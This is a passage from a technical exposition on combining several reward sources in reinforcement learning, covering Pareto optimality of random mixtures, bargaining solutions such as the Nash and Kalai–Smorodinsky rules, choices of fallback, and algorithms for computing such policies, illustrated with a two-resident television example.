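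Σⱼ pⱼ × (w₁R₁(πⱼ) + … + wₙRₙ(πⱼ)),

which is the average score of the individual optima. Let M be the highest score that any allowed policy reaches with these weights. No individual optimum can score above M, so the average equals M only if every one of them scores exactly M. The mixture therefore maximises a weighted sum only if each individual optimum maximises the same sum.

When the achievable set is a polytope, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the rewards with all weights positive. The mixture is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when all the individual optima maximise the same such sum, which requires them to lie on one flat face of the set's boundary.

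Plans A and B fail this test. Plan A is best only if w₁ is at least four times w₂, and plan B only if w₂ is at least four times w₁. No positive weights meet both conditions.

The test doesn't depend on the probabilities pⱼ, so a biased coin fails it too. If the agent draws A with probability 0.9, the returns are (9, 1), and C alone is no longer better for resident 1. But drawing A with probability 0.6 and C otherwise returns (9.2, 3.2), which is better for both residents. C also doesn't have to beat the coin toss by itself. If C were worth (9, 2), resident 2 would prefer the fair coin, but drawing C with probability 0.6 and B otherwise would return (5.4, 5.2), which is better for both residents than the fair coin's (5, 5).

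Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, define a version of Pareto optimality that measures the size of the loss. A policy is ε-Pareto-optimal if no other policy raises every source's return by at least ε and at least one source's return by more than ε. The smallest ε for which the fair coin toss between A and B meets this definition is 3.

If the mixture fails the test, some policy is better for at least one source and no worse for the others, though not necessarily better for all of them. With two sources, both can then gain unless the mixture already gives one of them its maximum. If a policy helps only source 1, the designer can make both gain by mixing in a small probability of following source 2's optimal policy. With three sources, a gain for all may not be possible. Suppose the three individually optimal policies return (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (5, 5, 10).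 Choosing among them with equal probability returns about (5, 5, 3.3), so always following the third policy triples source 3's return without lowering the others. Sources 1 and 2 still can't both gain, because their returns always add up to 10.

### How much a mixture can lose

If no return is negative and the mixture draws each of the n sources with equal probability, it guarantees every source at least 1/n of its maximum return. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, call this amount the proportional share. No joint policy can give a source more than its maximum, so a joint policy can give each source at most n times what the mixture gives it.

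Some problems come close to this limit. Suppose each of ten residents has a favourite film worth 10 to them and 0 to the other nine, and a documentary is worth 9.9 to everybody. Picking one of the ten favourites at random gives each resident 1 on average, while showing the documentary gives each 9.9.

The factor reaches exactly n only if there are ties. If the documentary were worth 10 to everybody, it would tie with each resident's favourite, but the draw would still miss it if every resident named their other favourite. A Pareto-optimal method avoids this because it always returns a policy that is best for everybody when one exists, as Alamdari and colleagues point out.

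The factor also depends on where zero is set on the return scale. Adding 90 to every return in the television example changes 5 and 8 to 95 and 98, which lowers the factor from 1.6 to 1.03 but leaves the difference at 3. In general, source i can gain at most (1 − pᵢ) × (its best return − its worst return) over the mixture, even when returns are negative. In the television example, this limit is 5.

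The proportional share protects single sources but not groups. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (2026) defines a stricter standard, the core, which a lottery meets if no group can object to it. A group can object if it would prefer another lottery even after multiplying that lottery's returns by the group's share of the population. Resident 1 alone can't object to the coin toss, since half of the resident's highest possible return, 10, is no more than the 5 the toss gives. Both residents together can object, because their share is 1 and plan C gives them 8 each.

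### Where the gains come from

Plan C is better than the coin toss because the same films please both residents. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on the long-term future, calls something that serves two views at once a "hybrid good". If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) imagines one faction that wants as many staples as possible and another that wants paperclips. If somebody designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside, the same material can serve both.

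Similar interests don't always make hybrid goods easier to find. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but pray to different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. No act of worship serves both gods, so Annie would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob.

Sources can also gain when they care about different decisions, even if no single decision offers a compromise. Conitzer and colleagues describe a couple, Alice and Bob, who disagree about both dinner and a film. Suppose dinner is worth 8 to Alice and 2 to Bob, the film is worth 2 to Alice and 8 to Bob, and each gets the points only when their own choice wins. Tossing one coin for the whole evening, or a separate coin for each decision, gives each of them 5 on average. If Alice chooses dinner and Bob chooses the film, each gets 8, the same return vector as plan C.

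*Moral Trade* applies this idea to people with different moral priorities. Victoria cares much more about animals than about poverty, and Paul doesn't think that animals matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks the extra donations are well worth the small sacrifice, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost. Here the fallback is what each would do alone rather than a coin toss.

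One policy can also beat the mixture for every source when returns diminish. Suppose two residents share an hour of television, and a resident who gets a fraction x of it earns √x. Tossing a coin for the whole hour gives each an expected return of 0.5, while splitting it equally gives each √0.5, or about 0.71. With n residents, an equal split gives each 1/√n, which is √n times the 1/n they would expect from a random draw. Both residents can gain even if only one has diminishing returns. If resident 1 earns √x and resident 2 earns x, giving 36 per cent of the hour to resident 1 and the rest to resident 2 yields returns of 0.6 and 0.64, compared with 0.5 each from the coin toss.

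Since a return adds up rewards over time, the rewards themselves have to diminish. A resident's first half-hour of watching might earn a reward of 0.71 and the second 0.29. The agent's situation must then include how much each resident has already watched.

With increasing returns, the coin toss is better than splitting. If each resident earns x² from x hours, half an hour is worth only 0.25, while an even chance of a full hour is worth 0.5 on average. Tomasik gives the example of somebody who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. That person would prefer an even chance of getting all the matter in the universe to a guaranteed half.

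### When there is nothing to gain

Suppose instead that each resident's return is the fraction of the hour they get, x for resident 1 and 1 − x for resident 2. The returns add up to 1 for every split, so both individual optima maximize the equally weighted sum, and the coin toss passes the test. Splitting the hour gives the same returns as the toss, and no policy gives both residents more.

The two residents can earn at different rates in their own units. If resident 2's reward is five times as large, dividing resident 2's weight by five restores the tie. But a gain would be possible if one resident valued the first half-hour more and the other valued the second more, as with Alice and Bob's evening.

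A coin toss is most useful when the good being allocated can't be divided. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) gives the simplest case, with two people and two possible outcomes that each benefit only one of them. Any fixed choice leaves one person with nothing, so it can't guarantee both people any positive fraction of their proportional share. A fair coin toss gives each person exactly their proportional share in expectation.

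### Before the draw and after it

Economists call a lottery ex-post efficient if every outcome it might select is Pareto-optimal, and ex-ante efficient if no other lottery is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else. The coin toss between A and B is ex-post but not ex-ante efficient.

A random dictatorship is always ex-post efficient if nobody has tied favourites, because any change from the selected person's favourite would make that person worse off. This does not guarantee ex-ante efficiency, which requires one set of weights that makes all the favourites best. Before the coin toss, both residents would prefer plan C to the toss. Once the coin has landed on A, resident 1 would lose 2 by switching to C, so checking each result separately never reveals the improvement. By Gibbard's corollaries, a strategyproof rule must be a random dictatorship to be ex-post efficient,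 and must follow one fixed voter to be ex-ante efficient.

The two kinds of efficiency can differ even when people report only which outcomes they approve of. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) gives an example with five people and four outcomes.

| Outcome | Who approves |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 3 and 4 |
| b | 2 and 5 |
| c | 1 and 5 |
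| d | 2 and 3 |

All four outcomes are Pareto-optimal. A fair coin toss between c and d gives everyone except person 4 a 50 per cent chance of an outcome they like. A fair coin toss between a and b gives all five people that chance. Random serial dictatorship, the random-order remedy for ties, sometimes selects c and sometimes d. Moving equal amounts of probability from c and d to a and b could therefore help person 4 without making anyone else worse off.

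In the television example, we can't detect the loss from the rankings alone. Resident 1 ranks the plans A, C, B and resident 2 ranks them B, C, A, whether C is worth 8 to each of them or only 3. If it were worth 3, the coin toss would be better. Echenique and colleagues define ex-ante efficiency using only rankings, so the toss between A and B satisfies their definition. It fails only a stronger definition that uses the actual returns. They credit Zhou (1990) with first showing that random serial dictatorship can fail the stronger one.

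A further problem arises when a designer relies on people to report how much they value the compromise. *Efficient Compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) studies a couple who rank three restaurants in opposite orders. Each partner values their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0, and only they know how much they value the middle one. With equal weights, the couple should choose the middle restaurant whenever its two values add up to more than 1. On this scale, Plan C is worth 0.8 to each source, so its total of 1.6 is well above that threshold.

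Each partner has an incentive to understate how much they value the compromise, to improve their chance of getting their favourite. A rule can discourage this by making a partner trade some chance of their favourite for a higher chance of the compromise. Börgers and Postl prove that no such rule always makes the efficient choice if the two partners' values for the compromise are independent and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds even if honesty only has to be a partner's best choice on average when the other partner is honest, a weaker requirement than Gibbard's. But in their numerical results, the best rules that keep both partners honest lose surprisingly little efficiency.

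### Ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik's main example is a conflict between two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0. If they are equally strong, fighting gives each an expected value of 50. Fighting is therefore an unplanned mixture of the two sides' preferred policies, in which each policy's probability is its side's chance of winning.

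Suppose the ecologists care more about the variety of species and large animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least and keeping some of every species. Tomasik estimates that each side might value this arrangement at about 60, and neither would risk losing everything.

He also sketches a curve of possible deals, on which the ecologists get 100 − x²/100 if the welfarists get x. An equal deal gives each side about 62. If the welfarists had only a 20 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth 20 to them and 80 to the ecologists. Any deal on the curve that gave the welfarists between 20 and about 45 would then be at least as good as fighting for both sides, and they would still have to choose one. The weaker side gets less because the deal reflects power, which Tomasik accepts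 as unavoidable.

A serious objection is that the winner may not keep the agreement. Tomasik acknowledges that such trades need institutions to make and enforce them, and that enforcement becomes much harder once one faction has taken control and faces no opposition. The winner is then in the same position as resident 1 after the coin has landed on A. A designer who trains a single policy for several rewards avoids this problem, as long as no source can change the policy afterwards.

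Forethought is more optimistic about enforcement, because superintelligent AI might make contracts that nobody can break. But the same technology could make threats more credible. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could commit to mistreating them unless an animal lover pays. Whether or not the animal lover pays, they may be worse off than if the other person had never existed. So a deal that improves on the fallback offers little protection if the other side can make the fallback worse.

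Forethought also doubts that views can gain much from combining their goals when each values every additional unit of resources equally, however much it already has. If each view's ideal use of a galaxy is very specific, a hybrid use may be hardly better for either than getting half the galaxy. Such views could also become more common, because as people get richer, they satisfy the desires whose returns diminish quickly and turn to the others.

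Tomasik agrees that there is no strict gain if the values are mutually exclusive and neither side minds risk. Without their hybrid design, the paperclip and staple factions would be indifferent between splitting the resources two-thirds to one-third and having those same chances of winning everything. But linear values rule out only the gains from diminishing returns. If the paperclip faction mainly needs planets for their iron and carbon, and a rival mainly needs stars for energy, both can gain by trading. Two factions that valued planets and stars in the same proportions would have nothing to trade.

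## Choosing among policies that improve every source

When every source can gain, they can usually share the gain in more than one way. Tomasik's welfarists, for example, could accept any deal worth between 20 and about 45 to them. In the television example, an agent that can draw plans at random can give the residents (8, 8), (8.5, 6) or (6, 8.5). All three are Pareto-optimal, and both residents prefer any of them to the coin toss, which gives (5, 5). Joint search therefore needs a rule for picking one.

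Source i's fallback is dᵢ, which is zero for both residents unless stated otherwise, as if the television stayed off until they agreed. The Pareto-optimal return vectors lie on two straight edges, one from A to C and the other from C to B. For each unit of return resident 1 loses, resident 2 gains 4 along the first edge but only ¼ along the second.

### Floors

A designer can maximise one source's return while guaranteeing the others a minimum, or floor:

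maximise R₁ subject to R₂ ≥ f.

With a floor of 5, the best policy draws C with probability 5/8 and A with probability 3/8, and returns (8.75, 5). Returns are linear in the visit counts d(s, a), so each floor adds one linear constraint to the planning problem, and linear programming can still solve it.

Floors are useful when a designer knows how much reward is enough for one source but can't say how much that reward is worth in terms of another's. The solution also gives this exchange rate. Raising the floor by 1 lowers resident 1's reward by a quarter of a point, so the chosen policy also maximises R₁ + ¼R₂. A and C tie under those weights, and the floor determines how often the agent draws each.

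The rule gives the whole surplus to the source without a floor. If resident 2's floor is 5, which is what the coin toss would have provided, resident 2 gains nothing from the agreement. Floors can also be incompatible. For example, no policy gives both residents 9, and the designer may discover this only after trying to meet both floors.

### Max-min

Another rule looks at the source that gains least and makes that gain as large as possible:

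maximise minᵢ (Rᵢ − dᵢ).

Economists call this the egalitarian solution. It can also be found with a linear programme, which maximises a number t subject to Rᵢ − dᵢ ≥ t for every source. In the television example the solution is C, where both residents gain 8.

When one source's return can't rise any further, max-min can rank a policy equal to a better one. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, source 1's return can't exceed 1, and the agent can achieve returns of either (1, 1) or (1, 2). The smaller return is 1 in both cases, so max-min doesn't distinguish them, although (1, 2) is better for source 2 and no worse for source 1. A max-min policy is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for all sources. Grand-Clément breaks such ties by choosing the policy with the largest sum of returns.

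He also connects the rule to weighted sums. The smallest of several returns equals their smallest weighted average over all non-negative weights that add up to 1. With a fallback of zero, a max-min policy is therefore the best choice if an opponent sets the weights afterwards.

### Measuring down from the ideal

The weighted Tchebycheff rule measures each source's shortfall from its best possible return, bᵢ, and makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible:

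minimise maxᵢ wᵢ(bᵢ − Rᵢ).

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a designer can reach every weakly Pareto-optimal policy by varying the Tchebycheff weights, even when policies must be deterministic. In the guinea pig's maze, no weighted sum selected location 4, which has 0.7 of hay and 0.4 of carrot. Its shortfalls from the ideal of (1, 1) are 0.3 and 0.6. Tchebycheff weights of 2 for hay and 1 for carrot do select it, because its largest weighted shortfall is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for location 3 and at least 1 for the other two.

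The rule also gives the designer finer control when randomness is allowed. On the edge between A and C, a weighted sum either selects one of the two endpoints or ranks every point equally. Tchebycheff weights of 6 and 1 select (9, 4), because its shortfalls of 1 and 6 both equal 6 after weighting.

A rule that considers only each source's shortfall from its best achievable result can leave a source below its fallback. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) found this with real data in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, which treats groups of people as parties to a bargain over a single prediction model. They predicted North Dakota workers' incomes from age, which is about ten times as useful for non-white workers as for white workers. The fallback was a model that predicts the average income for everybody. Minimising the largest unweighted shortfall captured 82 per cent of the possible improvement for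 non-white workers but minus 74 per cent for white workers, who were therefore worse off than under the fallback.

### The Nash product

John Nash's rule of 1950 multiplies the gains:

maximise (R₁ − d₁) × (R₂ − d₂) × … × (Rₙ − dₙ), with every Rᵢ ≥ dᵢ.

At C the product is 8 × 8 = 64. Moving towards A or B lowers it.

Nash proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, provided the achievable set has no dents and some policy improves on the fallback for everybody:

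- **Pareto optimality.** The chosen policy is Pareto-optimal.
- **Symmetry.** If the sources' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the unit or the zero point of one source's returns, including its fallback, doesn't change the chosen policy.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing policies that the rule didn't choose doesn't change the choice.

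Another argument comes from how two self-interested people might bargain. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a model in which they take turns proposing how to split something worth 1, and every refusal multiplies its value by δ, a number below 1. If the proposer gets a share σ, the other person could refuse, become the proposer and get δσ, so the first offer has to match that. Hence σ = 1 − δσ, or σ = 1/(1 + δ). The proposer gets two thirds if δ is 0.5 but only 50.25 per cent if δ is 0.99. As the two become more patient, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches Nash's.

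### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 to compare each source's gain with the most it could have gained:

maximise minᵢ (Rᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ),

where bᵢ is now source i's best return among policies that leave every source with at least its fallback. Plan C gives both residents 80 per cent of their greatest possible gain, and no policy gives both more. In the North Dakota data, Han and colleagues got 57 per cent of the possible improvement for each group.

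If the fallback is itself an available policy, the rule never chooses a policy that is worse than the fallback for any source. The fallback scores 0 for every source, so the lowest score of the policy it chooses is at least 0.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's axioms of Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. Suppose there are two reward sources, and new policies become available while the fallback and the first source's best return stay the same. Individual monotonicity then requires that the second source's return under the chosen policy not fall.

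The Nash product violates this axiom. Suppose the television gets a new series worth (10, 7.6). Each resident's best return is still 10, and whatever return resident 1 gets, resident 2 can now have at least as much as before. But the Nash product of the series is 76, more than C's 64, so the agent switches to the series and resident 2's return falls from 8 to 7.6. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the agent mixes the series with plan B, and both residents get about 8.06. Han and colleagues point out that in machine learning, a more capable model can therefore harm some of the groups it serves under the Nash rule.

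The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates Nash's axiom instead. If plan A is removed, resident 1's best return falls from 10 to 8. Plan C would then give resident 1 100 per cent of their best return and resident 2 only 80 per cent, so the choice moves to (6.67, 8.33). Resident 1 loses 1.33 because of the removal of a plan that the agent would never have used. Under the Nash rule, the agent stays with C.

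This counts against the rule only if the lost option should matter. Arguably it should, because plan A showed how much resident 1 gave up by accepting C, and that sacrifice deserved some credit. But if extreme options on the menu benefit a source, there is an incentive to invent them. The axioms conflict, so Han and colleagues suggest that designers choose the rule based on which axiom matters most in their setting.

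With more than two sources, no rule satisfies all four of the Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms. In the previous section's example, three policies were worth (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (5, 5, 10). The lowest share can be at most 50 per cent, and both (5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 10) reach that limit. Ties like this are usually broken by comparing the second-lowest shares, then the third-lowest, which selects (5, 5, 10). The rule with this tie-break satisfies a weaker form of monotonicity. The Nash product selects (5, 5, 10) without a tie-break.

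### Multiplying resident 2's reward by five

If resident 2's reward is five times as large, the plans are worth A = (10, 0), B = (0, 50) and C = (8, 40). The fallback is still zero.

| Rule | Choice on the original scale | Choice after rescaling | Same choice in original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | (8, 8) | (0, 50) | (0, 10) |
| Floor of 5 for source 2 | (8.75, 5) | (9.75, 5) | (9.75, 1) |
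| Max-min | (8, 8) | (9.5, 9.5) | (9.5, 1.9) |
| Tchebycheff, equal weights | (8, 8) | (4.4, 44.4) | (4.4, 8.9) |
| Nash | (8, 8) | (8, 40) | (8, 8) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (8, 8) | (8, 40) | (8, 8) |

The equal-weight sum now selects resident 2's favourite. Max-min shifts towards resident 1, because resident 2's larger numbers make resident 2 look well off. Under max-min, the agent draws A on 76 per cent of runs and C on the rest, which equalises the two returns at about 9.5. Tchebycheff favours resident 2, whose shortfalls now look larger, and leaves resident 1 with less than the coin toss would.

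Multiplying one source's rewards by five makes the Nash product five times as large at every policy, so the same policy still maximises it. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the factor of five cancels within the fraction. Dividing by bᵢ − dᵢ is similar to the normalisation used for weighted sums, but the range runs from the fallback to the best return, so returns worse than the fallback don't affect it.

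Garrido-Merchán's summary table lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as not scale invariant, which appears to be a mistake, since his own formula divides by each party's possible gain. He also gives an example in which this rule and the Nash rule split a pie differently between two people. One values a share x at x, and the other values a share y at √y. The first person gets 67 per cent under the Nash rule and 62 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Garrido-Merchán attributes the gap to the Nash rule's scale invariance, but both rules are scale invariant. They differ here because the Nash rule depends on the product of gains near the chosen point, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on each person's best case.

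Max-min is more attractive when the returns have a common unit. It satisfies strong monotonicity, meaning that no source does worse when new policies become available, even if those policies raise the best returns possible for other sources. Han and colleagues treat this as the main reason to choose it over a scale-invariant rule.

Under max-min, resident 2 could raise their true return from 8 to 9.5 by dividing all the numbers they report by five. Rescaling doesn't help them under the Nash rule, but, as with normalisation, misreporting how the plans compare still can. If resident 2 claims that C is worth only 4, the agent chooses B with probability 1/6 and C otherwise. This raises resident 2's true return to 8.33 and lowers resident 1's to 6.67.

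### The weights behind the Nash choice

Every Nash choice also maximises a weighted sum. Let R* be its return vector and R any other achievable one. Suppose the agent follows the policy behind R with a tiny probability ε and the Nash policy otherwise. The logarithm of source i's gain then changes by about ε × (Rᵢ − Rᵢ*)/(Rᵢ* − dᵢ). Since R* has the largest product of gains, it also has the largest sum of their logarithms, so these changes can't add up to more than zero:

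Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ*) / (Rᵢ* − dᵢ) ≤ 0.

No achievable vector therefore has a larger weighted sum than R* when the weights are

wᵢ = 1 / (Rᵢ* − dᵢ).

Sources that gain more get smaller weights. At C, both weights are 1/8. Multiplying resident 2's reward by five reduces that resident's weight to 1/40, which cancels the multiplication.

Apart from settling ties, joint search by the Nash rule therefore reaches only policies that weighted sums can also reach. In an ordinary weighted sum, the designer chooses the weights before seeing what the agent can achieve, whereas under the Nash rule the designer chooses the fallback, and the weights follow from it and the achievable set. Floors also set the weights indirectly, since the implied weight is the exchange rate at the floor.

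If the fallback is zero and no return is negative, the inequality also implies that the Nash choice is always in the core, the standard for groups from the previous section. Adding n to both sides gives Σᵢ (Rᵢ − dᵢ)/(Rᵢ* − dᵢ) ≤ n. If a group of k sources objected, some other lottery would have to give every member at least n/k times its Nash return, and at least one member more. The group's k terms alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible. For a single source, being in the core guarantees at least 1/n of its best return, as the mixture does.

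### Who sets the fallback

A resident with a better alternative can insist on more. Suppose resident 1 could get 7 without an agreement and resident 2 would get nothing, so the fallback is (7, 0). The Nash product at C is now 1 × 8 = 8. Drawing A on a quarter of runs and C on the rest returns (8.5, 6), with a product of 1.5 × 6 = 9, the highest of any policy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice gives resident 1 more, at about (8.8, 4.9). Max-min gives resident 1 the most, at (9.4, 2.4), where each resident gains 2.4 over the fallback.

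Small changes in the fallback may not change the Nash choice. C is the best plan for any weights whose ratio is between ¼ and 4, so it remains the Nash choice as long as neither resident's gain at C is more than four times the other's. If resident 2's fallback is zero, resident 1's can rise to 6 before the choice changes. If the boundary is smooth, however, any change in the fallback shifts the choice. On Tomasik's curve of possible deals, with fallbacks of 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, the Nash choice gives them about 33 and 89 respectively, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice is nearly the same.

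Garrido-Merchán observes that designers have to specify the fallback but usually leave it implicit. Maximising the plain product of the returns, for instance, sets the fallback to zero. That is a substantial assumption when the zero point of a reward is arbitrary, because adding a constant to one source's returns but not to the fallback changes the Nash choice.

Han and colleagues use a simple default model as the fallback, such as one that always predicts the average. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) derives the fallback from the problem. Its algorithm first lets the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, records each one's loss there, and then maximises the product of the improvements on those losses. The designer doesn't have to choose fallback values by hand, but an objective that does well in the competition also starts the bargaining from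 a stronger position.

People who supply the rewards have a reason to influence the fallback. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes that players can strengthen their bargaining position by improving their own fallback. Making another player's fallback worse can have the same effect, even if it also somewhat hurts the player who does it.

Using the mixture as the fallback guarantees that nobody does worse than under the coin toss, but it allows the same sabotage as Armstrong's rule. If resident 1 names the policy worth (9.9, −90) as their favourite, their own fallback drops from 5 to 4.95, while resident 2's drops from 5 to −40. The Nash product is then about 146 at C and 202 at A, so the agent chooses A, which gives resident 1 10 and resident 2 0. Both do better than their new fallbacks, but an honest report would have given each of them 8.

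A designer can avoid this by choosing a fallback that no source controls, such as how the agent behaved before the change. Threats aren't a concern with fixed graders, so the designer can set each one's fallback by judging what minimum it should be guaranteed. If the fallbacks are so high that no policy meets them all, none of these rules for sharing a gain will work.

### Finding the policy

The Nash weights depend on the returns of the policy they are used to find, so the designer can't compute them in advance. The designer can instead start with a guess and improve it. The steps below apply the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to maximise a smooth function over a convex set, to the sum of the logarithms of the gains.

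1. Start with a policy, or a mixture of policies, that gives every source more than its fallback. Call its return vector R.
2. Give each source the weight wᵢ = 1/(Rᵢ − dᵢ).
3. Solve the ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the single reward Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ. Call the new policy's return vector V.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with probability η, so that the return vector becomes (1 − η)R + ηV. Choose the η that makes the product of gains largest.
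5. Repeat from step 2 until Σᵢ wᵢ(Vᵢ − Rᵢ) is close to zero. This number is an upper limit on how much the sum of the logarithms can still rise.

With a fallback of (7, 0) and plan C as the start, the gains are 1 and 8, so the weights are 1 and 1/8. A scores 10, C scores 9 and B scores 1.25, so the agent adds A to the mixture. If A's share is η, the product of gains is (1 + 2η)(8 − 8η), which is largest at η = ¼. The new returns are (8.5, 6), and the new weights are 2/3 and 1/6. A and C now tie at 6.67, so the process stops after one round.

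The mixing in step 4 is essential because an agent that replaced its old policy with the new one would switch from C to A, where resident 2 gains nothing and would need an infinite weight. It would then switch to B, which gives resident 1 less than the fallback. The final mixture draws one policy at the start of each run, and the formula from the section on mixing converts the mixture into a single policy with the same returns.

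Linear programming can find max-min and Kalai–Smorodinsky policies when the environment is small and known. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule needs one extra calculation per source to find that source's best return. When the agent has to learn about the environment as it acts, Qiu and colleagues solve the Tchebycheff problem by alternating between updating the policy and updating the weights. They prove that the number of runs needed to get within ε of the best value grows roughly as 1/ε². Their other algorithm explores once, without knowing the designer's weights, and can then compute a policy for any weights. For neural networks, researchers also apply Nash's idea to individual training updates. The Nash-MTL method does this, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) runs it on language models.

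*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) considers any function that improves whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same. It proves that the policy that is best under such a function is Pareto-optimal, and that a mixture of at most K Pareto-optimal deterministic policies achieves it, where K is the number of objectives. This is because the best policy lies on the boundary of the achievable set, whose flat faces have at most K − 1 dimensions. Any point on such a face is a weighted average of at most K of its corners, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. For example, the (8.5, 6) policy mixes A and C.

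Their proof covers long-run averages in finite environments where the agent can't get permanently stuck in one part. The Nash product meets the condition on the function wherever every gain is positive. Max-min doesn't, because raising the larger of two returns leaves the smaller one unchanged, but the result still holds if ties between max-min policies are broken in favor of a Pareto-optimal one.

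### Average returns and single runs

So far, the rules have applied to expected returns, so the agent averages each source's reward over many runs and then multiplies the averages or takes the smallest. Someone who cares about every run would instead apply the rule to each run's rewards and then average the results. The order matters for these rules, though not for a weighted sum.

The coin toss between A and B has expected returns of (5, 5), whose product is 25. But one resident gets 0 in every run, so the average product is 0. Whether the agent multiplies before or after averaging can also change which policy is best. With a fallback of (7, 0), the mixture worth (8.5, 6) scores 9 and C scores 8 if the agent multiplies the expected gains. If the agent instead multiplies the gains in each run and then averages, the mixture scores 0 whenever it draws A and 8 whenever it draws C. Its average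 is 6, so C is better.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) illustrates the single-run view with a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods. Before it must recharge, the taxi can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, two in the second, or one in each. Choosing between the first two options by a fair coin toss averages 1.5 rides in the first neighbourhood and 1 in the second, which is at least as good for both as the third option. But only the third option serves both neighbourhoods before the taxi recharges, so it is better if each period between recharges matters separately.

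Ordinary dynamic programming fails in both cases, for different reasons. It works backwards from the end of a run, finding the best action in each situation from the value of the situations that follow. This relies on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the reward now plus the expected value of what comes next, but a product or a minimum doesn't split this way.

When the objective is a function of expected returns, such as their product, the best action in one situation can depend on what the agent would have done in another. Suppose the agent enters the left or the right room with equal probability. Its options, written as rewards from two sources, are (10, 0) or (4, 4) in the left room and (0, 10) or (4, 4) in the right. If it maximizes the product of the two rewards in each room separately, it takes (4, 4) both times. If it takes (10, 0) on the left and (0, 10) on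 the right, its expected returns are (5, 5), which is better for both sources. The Frank–Wolfe method avoids this dependence between rooms because each round is an ordinary problem with a single reward, which dynamic programming can solve.

When the rule applies to each run, the best action depends on what the agent has already earned. Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0) in the rest of its run and wants to maximise the product of the totals. If it has earned nothing so far, it should take (1, 1), because 1 × 1 is more than 10 × 0. If it has already earned (0, 10), it should take (10, 0), because 10 × 10 is more than 1 × 11.

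Their solution is to include the accumulated rewards in the description of the situation. Let V(s, G, t) be the best expected result from situation s, with rewards G already earned and t steps left. When t is 0, V is the function applied to G. Before that,

V(s, G, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, G + γᵀ⁻ᵗ r(s, a), t − 1), summed over every next situation s′,

where T is the length of the run and r(s, a) is the list of rewards for the action. Dynamic programming works again, but the number of possible values of G can be enormous. Peng and colleagues round G to a grid and prove that the result is close to optimal if small changes in the rewards have only small effects on the function. For a fixed number of sources, the computing time grows polynomially with the number of situations and actions. Each additional source adds another dimension to the grid, so the method is practical only when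 there are few sources.

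## When the sources disagree about the facts

Every method so far assumes that the sources agree on what each action leads to. If they don't, an agent with fixed weights can leave every source worse off, by that source's own expectations, than another policy would. Critch (2017) proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* and worked out how the weights have to change.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

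In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give a cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's camera will show a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will show a green one. Each knows what the other believes.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total they actually get |
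|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Give it to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 | 30 |

The coin toss is the mixture of the two individual optima. An equal-weight sum with averaged beliefs selects the split, which has the highest total whatever the colour. But both owners prefer the third policy, which is effectively a bet. Each believes they will win it with probability 0.9, which gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

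A bet on the weather can also beat plan C in the television example. Suppose resident 1 is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and resident 2 is 90 per cent sure that it won't. Following plan A if it rains and plan B if it stays dry is worth 9 to each resident by their own estimate, while plan C is worth 8. Their disagreement means that plan C is no longer Pareto-optimal by their own expectations, even though the weather affects neither resident's reward.

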